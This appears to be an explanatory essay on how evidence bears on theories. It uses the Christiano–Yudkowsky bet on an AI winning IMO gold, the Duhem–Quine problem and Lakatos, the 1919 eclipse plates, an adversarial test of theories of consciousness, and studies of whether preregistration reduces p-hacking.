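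Christiano and Yudkowsky bet for credibility on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold, within the contestants' time limits, at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%, a figure he later treated as exact.

| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio | Credit |
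|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.1 | 0.13 bit to Christiano |

Christiano could win very little because both men thought that "no gold" was the likely result. Even Yudkowsky, by his own estimate, could expect an average gain of only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. At that rate, it would take around a hundred independent bets of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1 between the two men. Christiano called such updates "slow going" and wished that they had more bets. He also suggested that Yudkowsky, whose figure stayed at 16%, should name a higher probability if he thought a gold deserved more than one bit. At 40%, a gold would have moved the odds toward Yudkowsky by a factor of 5, but no gold would have moved them toward Christiano by a factor of 1.5.

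Christiano also wrote down beforehand how his views would change if an AI won gold. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, from 25% to perhaps 40%. He would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to far more powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. These changes multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. If the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would raise both probabilities by less. He would not make these updates for a silver or bronze.

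At first Christiano also said that someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold, or Christiano 1.1 times the weight without one. A commenter called this far too strong, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and proposed factors of about 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano largely agreed, moved the passage to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

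The factor of 2 correctly compares 16% with 8%, but those numbers may not represent the theories behind them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they do, and a 90% chance that both theories, properly worked out, would imply 12%. The probability of a gold is then 0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 12% = 12.4% under Yudkowsky's theory and 11.6% under Christiano's. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.07, close to the commenter's figure. Doubtful auxiliary assumptions weaken evidence for the same reason.

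### Gold in July 2025

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano used a page of the prediction-market site Manifold, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, to set out detailed rules for settling the bet. For example, there would be no partial credit, and a company could not make a hundred full-length attempts and report the best one. He also noticed that their predictions differed slightly. Yudkowsky had predicted that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant a system built before the July contest. He would have said 10% if companies could have kept trying the 2025 problems until December.

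The difference turned out not to matter. In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The IMO's graders marked Google's proofs, and OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. Christiano confirmed the result and the Manifold market resolved to "yes", so Yudkowsky won his bit. Neither man has said in the discussion under the original post how far the gold changed his mind.

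Christiano had also forecast only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads. He would have preferred to pick that problem after seeing the contest, but he thought it better to commit to a rule beforehand. It would usually be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arranging things) and problem 6 was algebra. The second exception applied in 2024, when Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. AlphaProof had also taken days rather than hours. In 2025 the hardest problem was problem 6, which both companies' models failed to solve. Christiano was right, but Yudkowsky had not given a probability for this event, so we can't calculate a likelihood ratio or give Christiano credit against him.

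### How much the gold medal revealed

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal was weak evidence of new mathematical ability because of the problems that happened to come up. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the difficulty of the five problems that the models solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth at 50, which he calls "brutal". An Olympiad normally has two hard problems, and only one other since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

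AI systems had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, and Google's Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national contest. A problem rated between 30 and 45 might have distinguished a modest improvement from a large one, but the 2025 contest had none. A slightly better system and a much better one would both probably have solved five problems and failed the sixth, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is close to 1. Epoch pointed out that the models may still have had new abilities that they had little chance to show in the contest. Epoch did credit them with reliability. They had one submission each, and they wrote five proofs without a logical gap in a form that no computer could check automatically.

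Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, thought the result much more important. The companies said they had used general-purpose language models without tools such as calculators or proof-checking software, whereas Google's 2024 system was specialized. He therefore expected similar gains in other kinds of reasoning. He also quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that scores depend heavily on conditions such as the time allowed and the number of attempts. Tao declined to comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its methods before the contest.

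Epoch AI's forecasts give Mowshowitz some support. Before the contest, it gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems and so win a bronze or silver medal. It gave only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6, or find a creative solution to any problem. Both models then solved problem 3. The 5% forecast earned a logarithmic score of −4.3.

Epoch could fairly reply that it named problem 3 because that problem is usually hard, and that in 2025 it was unusually easy. This explanation comes after the fact, but it relies on an outsider's ratings, and Epoch had warned before the contest that medals were a "fickle metric". The two assessments are also compatible, since the gold was good evidence that language models had become better at writing proofs but poor evidence that they had become creative.

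### Where the 8% and 16% came from

A gold medal can be strong evidence about language models but weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth or abrupt. Christiano said in 2022 that the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Both men were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in the field, so a sudden jump there would be weak evidence against smooth progress in crowded areas.

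His probability didn't come from a theory of AI progress either. He recalled on Manifold that he first thought a gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate that same week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without seeing any advance in AI. He concluded that the change was "not really about AI forecasting". When Yudkowsky gave his 16%, he said he would need to think more and look into the matter.

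This fits badly with the updates that Christiano had planned. Raising his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which is larger than the ratio between the two men's forecasts. If the bet had so little to do with whether progress is smooth, that probability should have moved much less.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had looked for better tests. Yudkowsky named events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. These are more closely related to the dispute, but they could take decades to settle, and Yudkowsky might win only when the world was about to end. Christiano also wanted to find something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve in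 time. After the gold, one commenter admitted to losing track of which models had produced the disagreement.

The Olympiad could have tested those models only if someone had calculated from each one how quickly AI should improve at such problems, and what 2025 score would be too high or too low to fit the model. Neither the 8% nor the 16% came from such a calculation.

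## When a prediction fails, what has been refuted?

When a result contradicts a prediction derived from a theory, the fault may lie in the theory or in any of the auxiliary assumptions behind the prediction. One such assumption is that the eclipse telescopes kept their focus.

If a theory and some auxiliary assumptions together imply a result, and the result does not occur, then the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic does not settle which. Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine problem*. Duhem, a French physicist, thought scientists had to use good judgement to decide. Quine, an American philosopher, went further and argued that people can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs.

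Some assumptions are so ordinary that nobody lists them. Douglas and Magnus give the example that it doesn't matter which day of the week a physicist runs an experiment.

### Dividing the blame

Probability is more helpful than logic here because we can calculate how much a failure should count against the theory and how much against its auxiliary assumptions. Suppose the theory starts with a 50% chance of being true, and the assumptions have an 80% chance of being true whether or not the theory is. If both are true, the predicted result is certain. Otherwise, it has a 30% chance of happening.

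If the prediction fails, the theory and the assumptions can't both be true. The probability that the theory is true, the assumptions are false and the prediction fails is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.07. The probability that the theory is false and the prediction fails is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. After a failure, the theory's probability is therefore 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.35), or about 17%. The table compares this with a case in which the assumptions had only a 30% chance of being true.

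| Assumptions before the test | Theory after a failure | Assumptions after a failure | Theory after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 67% | 74% |
| 30% | 41% | 18% | 63% |

When a prediction fails, a researcher who trusted her equipment has to give up most of her confidence in the theory. One who never trusted it can keep most of hers, but a success would also have raised her confidence less. Doubtful assumptions therefore protect a theory from a failed prediction only by making the test weaker, whatever its result.

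The calculation works only if the 80% or 30% is how sure the researcher was of the equipment before she saw the result. Suppose she was 80% sure, and has since learned only that the prediction failed. She should now be 67% sure of the equipment and 17% sure of the theory. If she decides in hindsight that she was only ever 30% sure of the equipment, she will wrongly conclude that the theory is 41% likely to be true.

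She can do better by checking the assumptions separately. If an independent check of the equipment raises her confidence in it to 99%, the same failure leaves the theory with a probability of about 1%. She can also test the theory again in a way that depends on different assumptions. Each failure multiplies the odds on the theory by the chance that the assumptions were false. If each test's assumptions are 80% likely to be true, two failures bring the theory's probability down to about 4%. If they are only 30% likely, it takes nine failures to bring it that low. But if all nine tests rely on the same doubtful assumption, the probability stays at 41% however often the prediction fails.

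### Repairs that lead to new discoveries

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who developed Popper's approach, thought scientists were often right to keep a theory after a failure. He described science as a competition between *research programmes*. Each programme has a *hard core* of claims that its supporters keep throughout, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. For Newtonian astronomers, the core was Newton's laws of motion and gravity, and the belt included the number of planets and their masses.

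By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where this planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later tried the same approach for Mercury, proposing that something closer to the sun was disturbing its orbit. Astronomers searched for such a planet, which they called Vulcan, for decades and never found it.

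Lakatos's test explains why Neptune was a triumph and Vulcan an embarrassment, although Le Verrier predicted both planets by the same reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programme is *theoretically progressive* if each new version predicts some new and unexpected fact, and *empirically progressive* if such predictions also come true. Both planets were new predictions, but astronomers found only Neptune. A programme is *degenerating* if its supporters keep adjusting it to fit failures without discovering anything new. Lakatos thought one programme defeats another by being more empirically progressive over the long run.

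He did not say how long the run should be. Believers in Vulcan could always propose looking again at the next eclipse. A theorist who proposes a repair can avoid this by stating what else should be true if the repair is right and how long people should search before giving up.

### Ad hoc repairs

People often dismiss a repair as *ad hoc*, meaning that somebody invented it to deal with one particular problem. That cannot be enough to condemn it, since Le Verrier invented Neptune to deal with Uranus. Popper added a further condition, that nobody can test the hypothesis independently of the problem it was meant to solve. The philosopher Elie Zahar then distinguished three ways in which a repair can be ad hoc:

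- it has no new consequences;
- it has new consequences, but nobody has confirmed any of them;
- it does not fit the basic ideas of the programme it is supposed to save.

The proposal that phlogiston has negative weight is a good example. If chemists used it only to explain why some substances get heavier as they burn, it had no new consequences. If they took it literally, it implied that charcoal, which they thought was rich in phlogiston because it burns almost completely, should have been remarkably light and left remains heavier than the charcoal itself. Charcoal leaves only a little ash, and explaining that would have required another repair. Negative weight also fitted badly with the idea that phlogiston was a material substance, because no other known substance had it.

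The philosopher Jarrett Leplin reserved the term "ad hoc" for a repair that has little support and covers up a deep problem in a theory that needs rebuilding. His definition fits Einstein's complaint about a proposal by the physicists Lorentz and FitzGerald. Many physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, but experiments had failed to detect the earth's motion through it. Lorentz and FitzGerald suggested that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect of that motion.

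Judgements about whether a repair is ad hoc can change. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an undetected particle, later called the neutrino, to account for energy that seemed to disappear in radioactive decay. The proposal looked like a desperate rescue until experimenters detected the particle in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites J. C. Hunt's argument that, because these judgements change and depend partly on taste, there may be no point in having a theory of ad hocness. Hunt may be right about the label, but researchers can still ask what else a repair implies and whether anyone has checked, as experimenters did for the neutrino.

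### The discarded plates from Sobral

Throwing out a measurement is also a repair, because it blames the instrument instead of the theory. Dyson did this with the plates from the second Sobral telescope, which on one reading favoured Newton. The astronomers suspected that the sun's heat had distorted the mirror that directed light into the telescope. But they knew what Einstein had predicted, and they might have been less strict with blurred plates that gave his value of 1.75 arcseconds.

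Mayo, who developed the idea of severe tests, defended the decision. She argued that the plates themselves gave the astronomers evidence of the fault, and that a telescope with a distorted mirror could not give a reliable figure whichever theory was right. Robert Hudson, another philosopher of science, doubted that the case was so clear, because informed people at the time could reasonably disagree about the mirror.

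As the worked example shows, if the telescope was unlikely to have been working properly, its result should hardly count against Einstein. But the reason for doubting the telescope has to be independent of that result. Davidson's doubts meet this condition because he voiced them before anyone had calculated a shift from the plates.

The plates also passed something like Lakatos's test. If the astronomers had misinterpreted blurred images, a better measurement of the same plates might give a different answer, and the remeasurement in the 1970s did. Dyson could not have known this in 1919, so Hudson may be right that the question was open then, even if Dyson made the right decision. There would have been less to argue about if the astronomers had written down before the eclipse how sharp a plate's images had to be for it to count.

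### A test that both sides helped to design

In an *adversarial collaboration*, supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment, and on what each possible result would mean, before anyone collects data. Research on consciousness particularly needed this, because only about 15% of experiments on its theories had ended up challenging a theory, and only 7% had tested more than one theory at once.

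*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results of one such collaboration. The group behind the paper, the Cogitate Consortium, included supporters of the two leading theories it tested and researchers who favoured neither.

*Integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters expect that network to lie mainly at the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, people become conscious of information when the brain amplifies it and broadcasts it widely. Its supporters give a central role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front.

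The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each image was clearly visible and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants watched for a few target images, so the researchers could study brain responses to images irrelevant to the task. They scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

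The theories' supporters helped set the predictions and the criteria for passing, but they took no part in collecting or analysing the data. For the two scanning methods, the analysts used a third of the data to settle their techniques and then ran the tests on the rest.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what someone is seeing? | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | In the prefrontal cortex too | Type of image at front and back; its orientation reliably only at the back |
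| What happens while an image stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the image | A burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; at the front, a burst only when the image appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Front and back, briefly | Neither pattern, on the agreed measure |

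The most serious failure for workspace theory was the missing second burst. When a face vanishes, leaving a blank screen, the viewer's experience clearly changes, so the workspace should have updated. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although the analysis could detect the pattern and found it at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. Participants could also see which way a face was turned, but this could be decoded from prefrontal activity only in the MEG data. Even there, decoding was about 35% accurate, compared with 33% by chance, and the signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

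Integrated information theory's main failed prediction was lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. The theory passed the test of whether activity lasts as long as the image, because the agreed rule required success on only one feature, such as whether the image was a face or an object. Information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, even when the face stayed in view longer, so the theory would have failed this test too under a stricter rule.

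### How the two camps responded

Supporters of integrated information theory counted the first two predictions as successes and questioned the assumptions behind the third. They pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and complained that the analysts had departed from the agreed plan by including electrodes that were less relevant to the theory.

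The shortage of electrodes is a reasonable excuse, and Ferrante and colleagues mention it too. The complaint about the plan is weaker, because they found similar results when they restricted the analysis to active electrodes. The suggestion about frequency is a repair of the protective belt. It draws on low-frequency synchrony already seen in the data, but that synchrony lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was mostly a by-product of the brain's immediate response to the image. The theory predicted synchrony for as long as the image was in view, so changing the frequency alone would not save the prediction.

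*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a reply from the workspace side, stresses the theory's successes. Prefrontal activity did rise briefly after an image appeared, whether or not the image mattered for the task. The reply puts the predicted window at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, which is wider than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in the agreed prediction. It also objects that the experiment used only clearly visible images, so it could not test the theory's most central claims, about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing.

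That may be a fair description of what matters most to workspace theory. But the theory's leading defender, Stanislas Dehaene, co-authored the *Nature* paper, and the consortium had chosen visible images so that nobody could blame a failure on weak signals. The objection also doesn't explain why the second burst was missing.

### What the agreement could and could not prevent

The agreement did stop both sides from choosing their measure afterwards. When the agreed measure of synchrony supported neither theory, the analysts tried another and found the brief links between the front and back of the brain that workspace theory predicts. In an ordinary study, researchers could have presented this as a confirmed prediction. Here readers can see that it came from a second measure, and that the theory still has to pass the same test on new data.

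The agreement did not require anyone to give up a theory. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core and a separate proposal about which parts of the brain carry it out. The experiment tested only the proposals about the brain, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that theorists could change those and keep the core. They adopted a version of Lakatos's approach and declined to name a winner. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in SciTechDaily's *Epic Brain Showdown Reveals Surprising Origins of Human Consciousness*, thought it had been clear that no single experiment would decisively refute either theory, because their assumptions and aims differ so much and the available methods are too coarse.

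Some critics doubt that the approach can ever rule out the many competing theories. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that there are more than two dozen theories, that each collaboration takes years and tests only a few, and that theorists normally revise their theories when new evidence comes in. Others are losing patience with the theories themselves. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports on a paper in which the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen conclude that grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth.

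Rivals can also share a false assumption. Both camps accepted that the chosen measure would detect synchrony if it was present, although Ferrante and colleagues warn that noise easily disturbs the measure. If both camps were wrong, we can learn little about either theory from the failed predictions. The best remedy is to test the same claims by other means. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan to do this in monkeys and mice, where they can alter prefrontal activity directly as well as record it.

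A separate collaboration, INTREPID, is comparing integrated information theory with two other theories, one of which is active inference. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes an INTREPID experiment that tests the idea that what we consciously see changes only when we actively look or pay attention. Participants watch a moving pattern that makes a stationary target fade from awareness. In one condition they then move their eyes to where the target was. In the other they keep their eyes still while the researchers move the image to reproduce the same view. If the target reappears no sooner when participants move their eyes than when the image moves, that is strong evidence against active inference.

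A successful prediction would be less informative. The rival theories have few implications for eye movements, so their supporters need extra assumptions to predict anything, and they predict either no difference or a difference in the same direction. INTREPID therefore also includes experiments aimed at the other theories. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of integrated information theory, which implies that differences in the brain's connections should distort perceived space even where there is no neural activity.

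The leaders of each theory have also recorded their confidence in every prediction, and the team will use these figures to weigh the results together. Robinson and colleagues expect confidence to be lower when a prediction needs extra assumptions. Recording confidence beforehand makes it harder for a theorist who was 80% sure of the assumptions to claim after a failure that they were only 30% sure.

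## Has preregistration made research more reliable?

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show that people can sense future events. Critics blamed selective reporting and analyses chosen after the fact. Wiseman and Watt (2026) recount in *Study preregistration* that this was a problem for the whole field, because Bem's methods were much like those of mainstream psychologists.

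Many psychologists have since taken up *preregistration*, which means making a dated record of hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting or examining the data. Unlike the two camps in the consciousness experiment, who settled their predictions together, a researcher who preregisters usually has no rival to object to a vague prediction.

### P-hacking and HARKing

Researchers usually call a result *statistically significant* if its *p-value*, the probability of getting data at least that extreme when there is no real effect, is below 5%. A single test of a useless treatment therefore has a 5% chance of giving a false positive. Twenty such tests, if independent, have a 64% chance of giving at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰, the same calculation as for the five health outcomes).

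*P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A researcher can do this with a single experiment, for instance by leaving out participants who seemed inattentive or by recruiting a few more. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so 20 of them usually carry less risk of a false positive than 20 independent tests, but the risk can still be large. Maziarz (2026), in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, cites a simulation of a few choices psychologists commonly make, such as switching between two outcome measures or dropping one of three conditions. Together, these choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to over 60%.

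*HARKing*, short for "hypothesising after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis found in the data as if it came first. Suppose a researcher tests whether a drug improves memory and finds no benefit overall, but notices that left-handed women remembered more when they took it. She then writes an introduction explaining why the drug should help left-handed women. Readers think they are seeing a risky prediction come true, when she has fitted her hypothesis to the evidence, and perhaps to noise, as in overfitting. They also can't tell how many other groups she looked at.

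Researchers can do both without meaning to deceive anyone. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020) point out in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* that many choices in a study seem arbitrary. Someone who picks the option that gives a significant result may sincerely believe it was the sensible one all along.

Journals make the problem worse when they favor significant results, a preference called *publication bias*. If 20 teams each test the same useless treatment once, there is again a 64% chance that at least one gets a significant result, even if they all do everything right. Teams that get one are then more likely to be published than the rest.

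### What a preregistration fixes

To preregister the memory study, the researcher would file a dated plan that she cannot later edit. It might state that she will recruit 200 adults, give half of them the drug for a week, leave out anyone who misses a dose, and compare the two groups' scores on one word-recall test. If she later reports a benefit for left-handed women on a different test, readers can see that she found it afterwards.

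Researchers who preregister a study can still run exploratory analyses, as long as they label them as exploratory. In *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, a PLOS Blogs report on a 2024 Royal Society workshop, Hilda Bastian quotes another participant's complaint that critics keep claiming otherwise.

An ordinary preregistration does not stop a journal from rejecting a dull result, or a researcher from leaving it unpublished. Pick, Takola and colleagues explain in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology* how a *Registered Report* goes further. The researcher sends a journal the introduction and methods before collecting any data, so there is still time to make changes that reviewers ask for. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the researcher follows the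 plan. Reviewers check this when the paper is finished. The researcher then has much less reason to p-hack, since publication no longer depends on a significant result. By 2024 more than 350 journals had adopted the format.

Ordinary preregistration has spread quickly too. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, found that the number of papers with a preregistered experiment in 19 leading economics journals rose from seven in 2017 to 190 in 2023. They also surveyed 519 researchers, who tended to find a significant result more credible if the test was preregistered.

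### How often preregistered hypotheses succeed

If preregistration prevents false positives, preregistered studies should report fewer positive results, and several groups have checked whether they do. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 standard psychology papers. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) compared the main result of 93 preregistered papers with 900 results from papers without preregistration. Only 16 of the 93 were self-described Registered Reports.

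In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies, excluding Registered Reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. Wiseman and Watt studied parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, and compared 100 hypotheses from a registry at the University of Edinburgh with 204 from papers without preregistration in the same journals.

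| Comparison | Kind of preregistration | Positive results with it | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mostly ordinary | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Ordinary | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Ordinary, but reviewed by the registry | 16% | 46.6% |

The 96% for standard papers is too high to be a full record of what psychologists found. Even if all their hypotheses were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect would support them only 80% of the time. The 44% for Registered Reports is easier to believe. We would expect that rate if about half of the hypotheses were true and studies had an 80% chance of supporting a true hypothesis and a 5% chance of supporting a false one. Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports reduce publication bias, false positives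 or both. Their comparison cannot separate the two, because the format addresses both.

Schäfer and Schwarz also compared the size of the effects, measured as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median was 0.36 without preregistration and 0.16 with it. Some of this gap probably has causes other than preregistration. More than half of the preregistered papers repeated earlier studies, and people may be keener to repeat a study when they doubt its result. The papers without preregistration also went back as far as 1912.

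Van den Akker and colleagues ran the most direct test of ordinary preregistration, and they preregistered it. They predicted that preregistered studies would have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found no clear difference on any of the three. They correctly predicted that researchers who preregistered would more often calculate in advance how many participants they needed (55% versus 23%) and would use larger samples (a median of 216 participants versus 116). The team concluded that there is no robust evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking or HARKing.

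One of their auxiliary assumptions is doubtful, though. In the preregistered studies, they counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. The other studies had no registered hypotheses, so there they counted nearly every test in the results section, including minor ones. This may be why they found only 68% positive results in ordinary papers, while Scheel and colleagues found 96%. If they had counted only the main hypotheses in both groups, they might have found a difference between them.

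### What parapsychology adds

In most of psychology, nobody knows how many hypotheses are true or, therefore, how many positive results to expect. Parapsychology is a useful exception for anyone who doubts that psychic abilities exist. If they don't exist and the experiments are sound, about 5% of the hypotheses should succeed by chance. The 46.6% success rate in papers without preregistration would then be mostly error, and preregistration seems to remove much of it.

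An earlier scheme had a similar result. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran a forerunner of Registered Reports, decades before mainstream psychologists adopted the idea. In papers published under the scheme, 8.4% of results were statistically significant, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers.

Wiseman and Watt think the Edinburgh registry works because its staff examine each plan closely. The staff have asked for revisions to almost every plan, and nobody can withdraw a plan after testing begins. On the large registries that most psychologists use, researchers can file a vague plan that nobody reviews. This could explain why van den Akker and colleagues found no difference, but the two comparisons also differ in subject and method. Watt helped to found the registry, and she and Wiseman describe their analysis as exploratory.

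A success rate of 16% is still about three times what chance would produce. Missing results can explain at most part of the excess. The registry held 53 studies meant to test a hypothesis, and 15 of them had no posted results. If those 15 had tested as many hypotheses per study as the rest and found nothing, the success rate would fall only to about 11%. Believers can take the remaining excess as a sign of psychic ability, but some researchers may have randomised badly or let participants pick up the answer by ordinary means. Preregistration doesn't prevent such flaws, because a researcher can preregister a flawed experiment and follow the plan exactly.

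### Vague plans and broken ones

Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, so researchers can study registration and analysis plans separately. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, and 44 of those had a detailed analysis plan.

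If researchers adjust their analyses until they pass the 5% significance threshold, there should be too many results just past it and too few just short of it. Brodeur and colleagues counted the results on each side and found that preregistration alone made almost no difference. Among preregistered trials, however, the share of these borderline results that were significant was about 10 percentage points lower when the trial had a detailed plan.

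Brodeur and colleagues also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one. The ratio was 1.38 for trials with a plan, 2.09 for trials registered without one, and 1.67 for trials without preregistration. Detailed plans may well help. It is hard to see, though, how registering a trial without a plan could lead to a higher ratio than not registering it at all, so the economists who do this may be an unusual group. In the threshold test, trials with a plan did not differ clearly from trials without preregistration, and the team calls this part of its work exploratory.

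Many of the registrations were too loose to constrain researchers. Brodeur and colleagues contrast the vague "health outcomes" with the specific "incidence of cardiac arrest". The vague version leaves as much room to choose a measure later as "engagement" did for the website team. About a third of the estimates in the preregistered articles were for outcomes the registration did not mention.

Researchers also depart from their plans without telling readers. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, examined meta-analyses, which combine the results of several studies statistically. Only 27% of the 1,403 that psychology journals published in 2021 had a preregistration that readers could find. In a random sample of 100 of these preregistered meta-analyses, the typical plan covered 13 of 23 important decisions, and only 7% of the plans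 stated a hypothesis. All 100 papers departed from their plans, typically nine times, and the authors typically failed to disclose eight of those departures.

These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted a decision as a departure if it appeared in the paper but not in the plan, so many departures filled gaps in the plan rather than contradicting it. Some changes also improve a study, such as when the planned test turns out not to suit the data, but readers can judge such a change only if the paper mentions it. Bastian describes a review of the first 27 studies to earn a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Fourteen included analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of those disclosed this.

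### Who chooses to preregister

In all of these comparisons, the researchers chose whether to preregister, so preregistered studies could differ from the others even if preregistration has no effect. Suppose there are 100 careful researchers, who get positive results half the time, and 100 careless ones, who get them 90% of the time, and that preregistering changes neither group's habits. If 80 of the careful researchers preregister and only 20 of the careless ones do, 58% of preregistered studies will have positive results, against 82% of the others, which is a wider gap than Schäfer and Schwarz found.

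Researchers may also decide whether to preregister based on the result they expect. Schäfer and Schwarz suggest that some preregister when they expect a small effect, to be sure of publishing it. At the Royal Society workshop, Anne Scheel pointed out that highly prestigious journals don't offer Registered Reports. Researchers who expect a spectacular result therefore have a reason to avoid the format, which would lower the share of positive results among Registered Reports.

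Matching studies by topic, as van den Akker and colleagues did, does not solve this problem, because careful and careless researchers can study the same topic. A funder could solve it by randomly choosing which of its grant holders must preregister and following up every project.

The case for Registered Reports depends less on such an experiment. The 96% rate of positive results in standard papers is implausibly high even if the researchers who choose Registered Reports differ from those who don't, and a journal that has promised to publish a study cannot reject it for a disappointing result. For ordinary preregistration, the evidence is consistent with a modest benefit from specific plans that somebody checks, and perhaps no benefit from other plans.

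### A registered hypothesis may test no theory

Some critics think the main problem is vague theories, which even a perfect plan doesn't fix. According to the theory of *ego depletion*, self-control draws on a limited supply. Suppose a psychologist preregisters the hypothesis that people who resist a plate of biscuits for ten minutes will give up sooner on a hard puzzle than people who don't, and fixes every detail of the analysis. The theory doesn't specify how large the supply is or how much of it the biscuits use up. If both groups keep trying for equally long, she can say that ten minutes was too short. If the biscuit group keeps going longer, she can say that the practice strengthened their self-control. The theory suggested her hypothesis but didn't imply it, so no result of the experiment can refute the theory.

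Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test can only be as informative as the link between the theory and the statistical model, so better statistics do little to improve a theory when that link is weak. They also reject the milder claim that preregistering encourages people to think harder about their theories, because they see little reason to expect better theories to result. The objection applies especially to psychology because, as a writer quoted in *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020) puts it, a field with less theory "has to leave more to the data".

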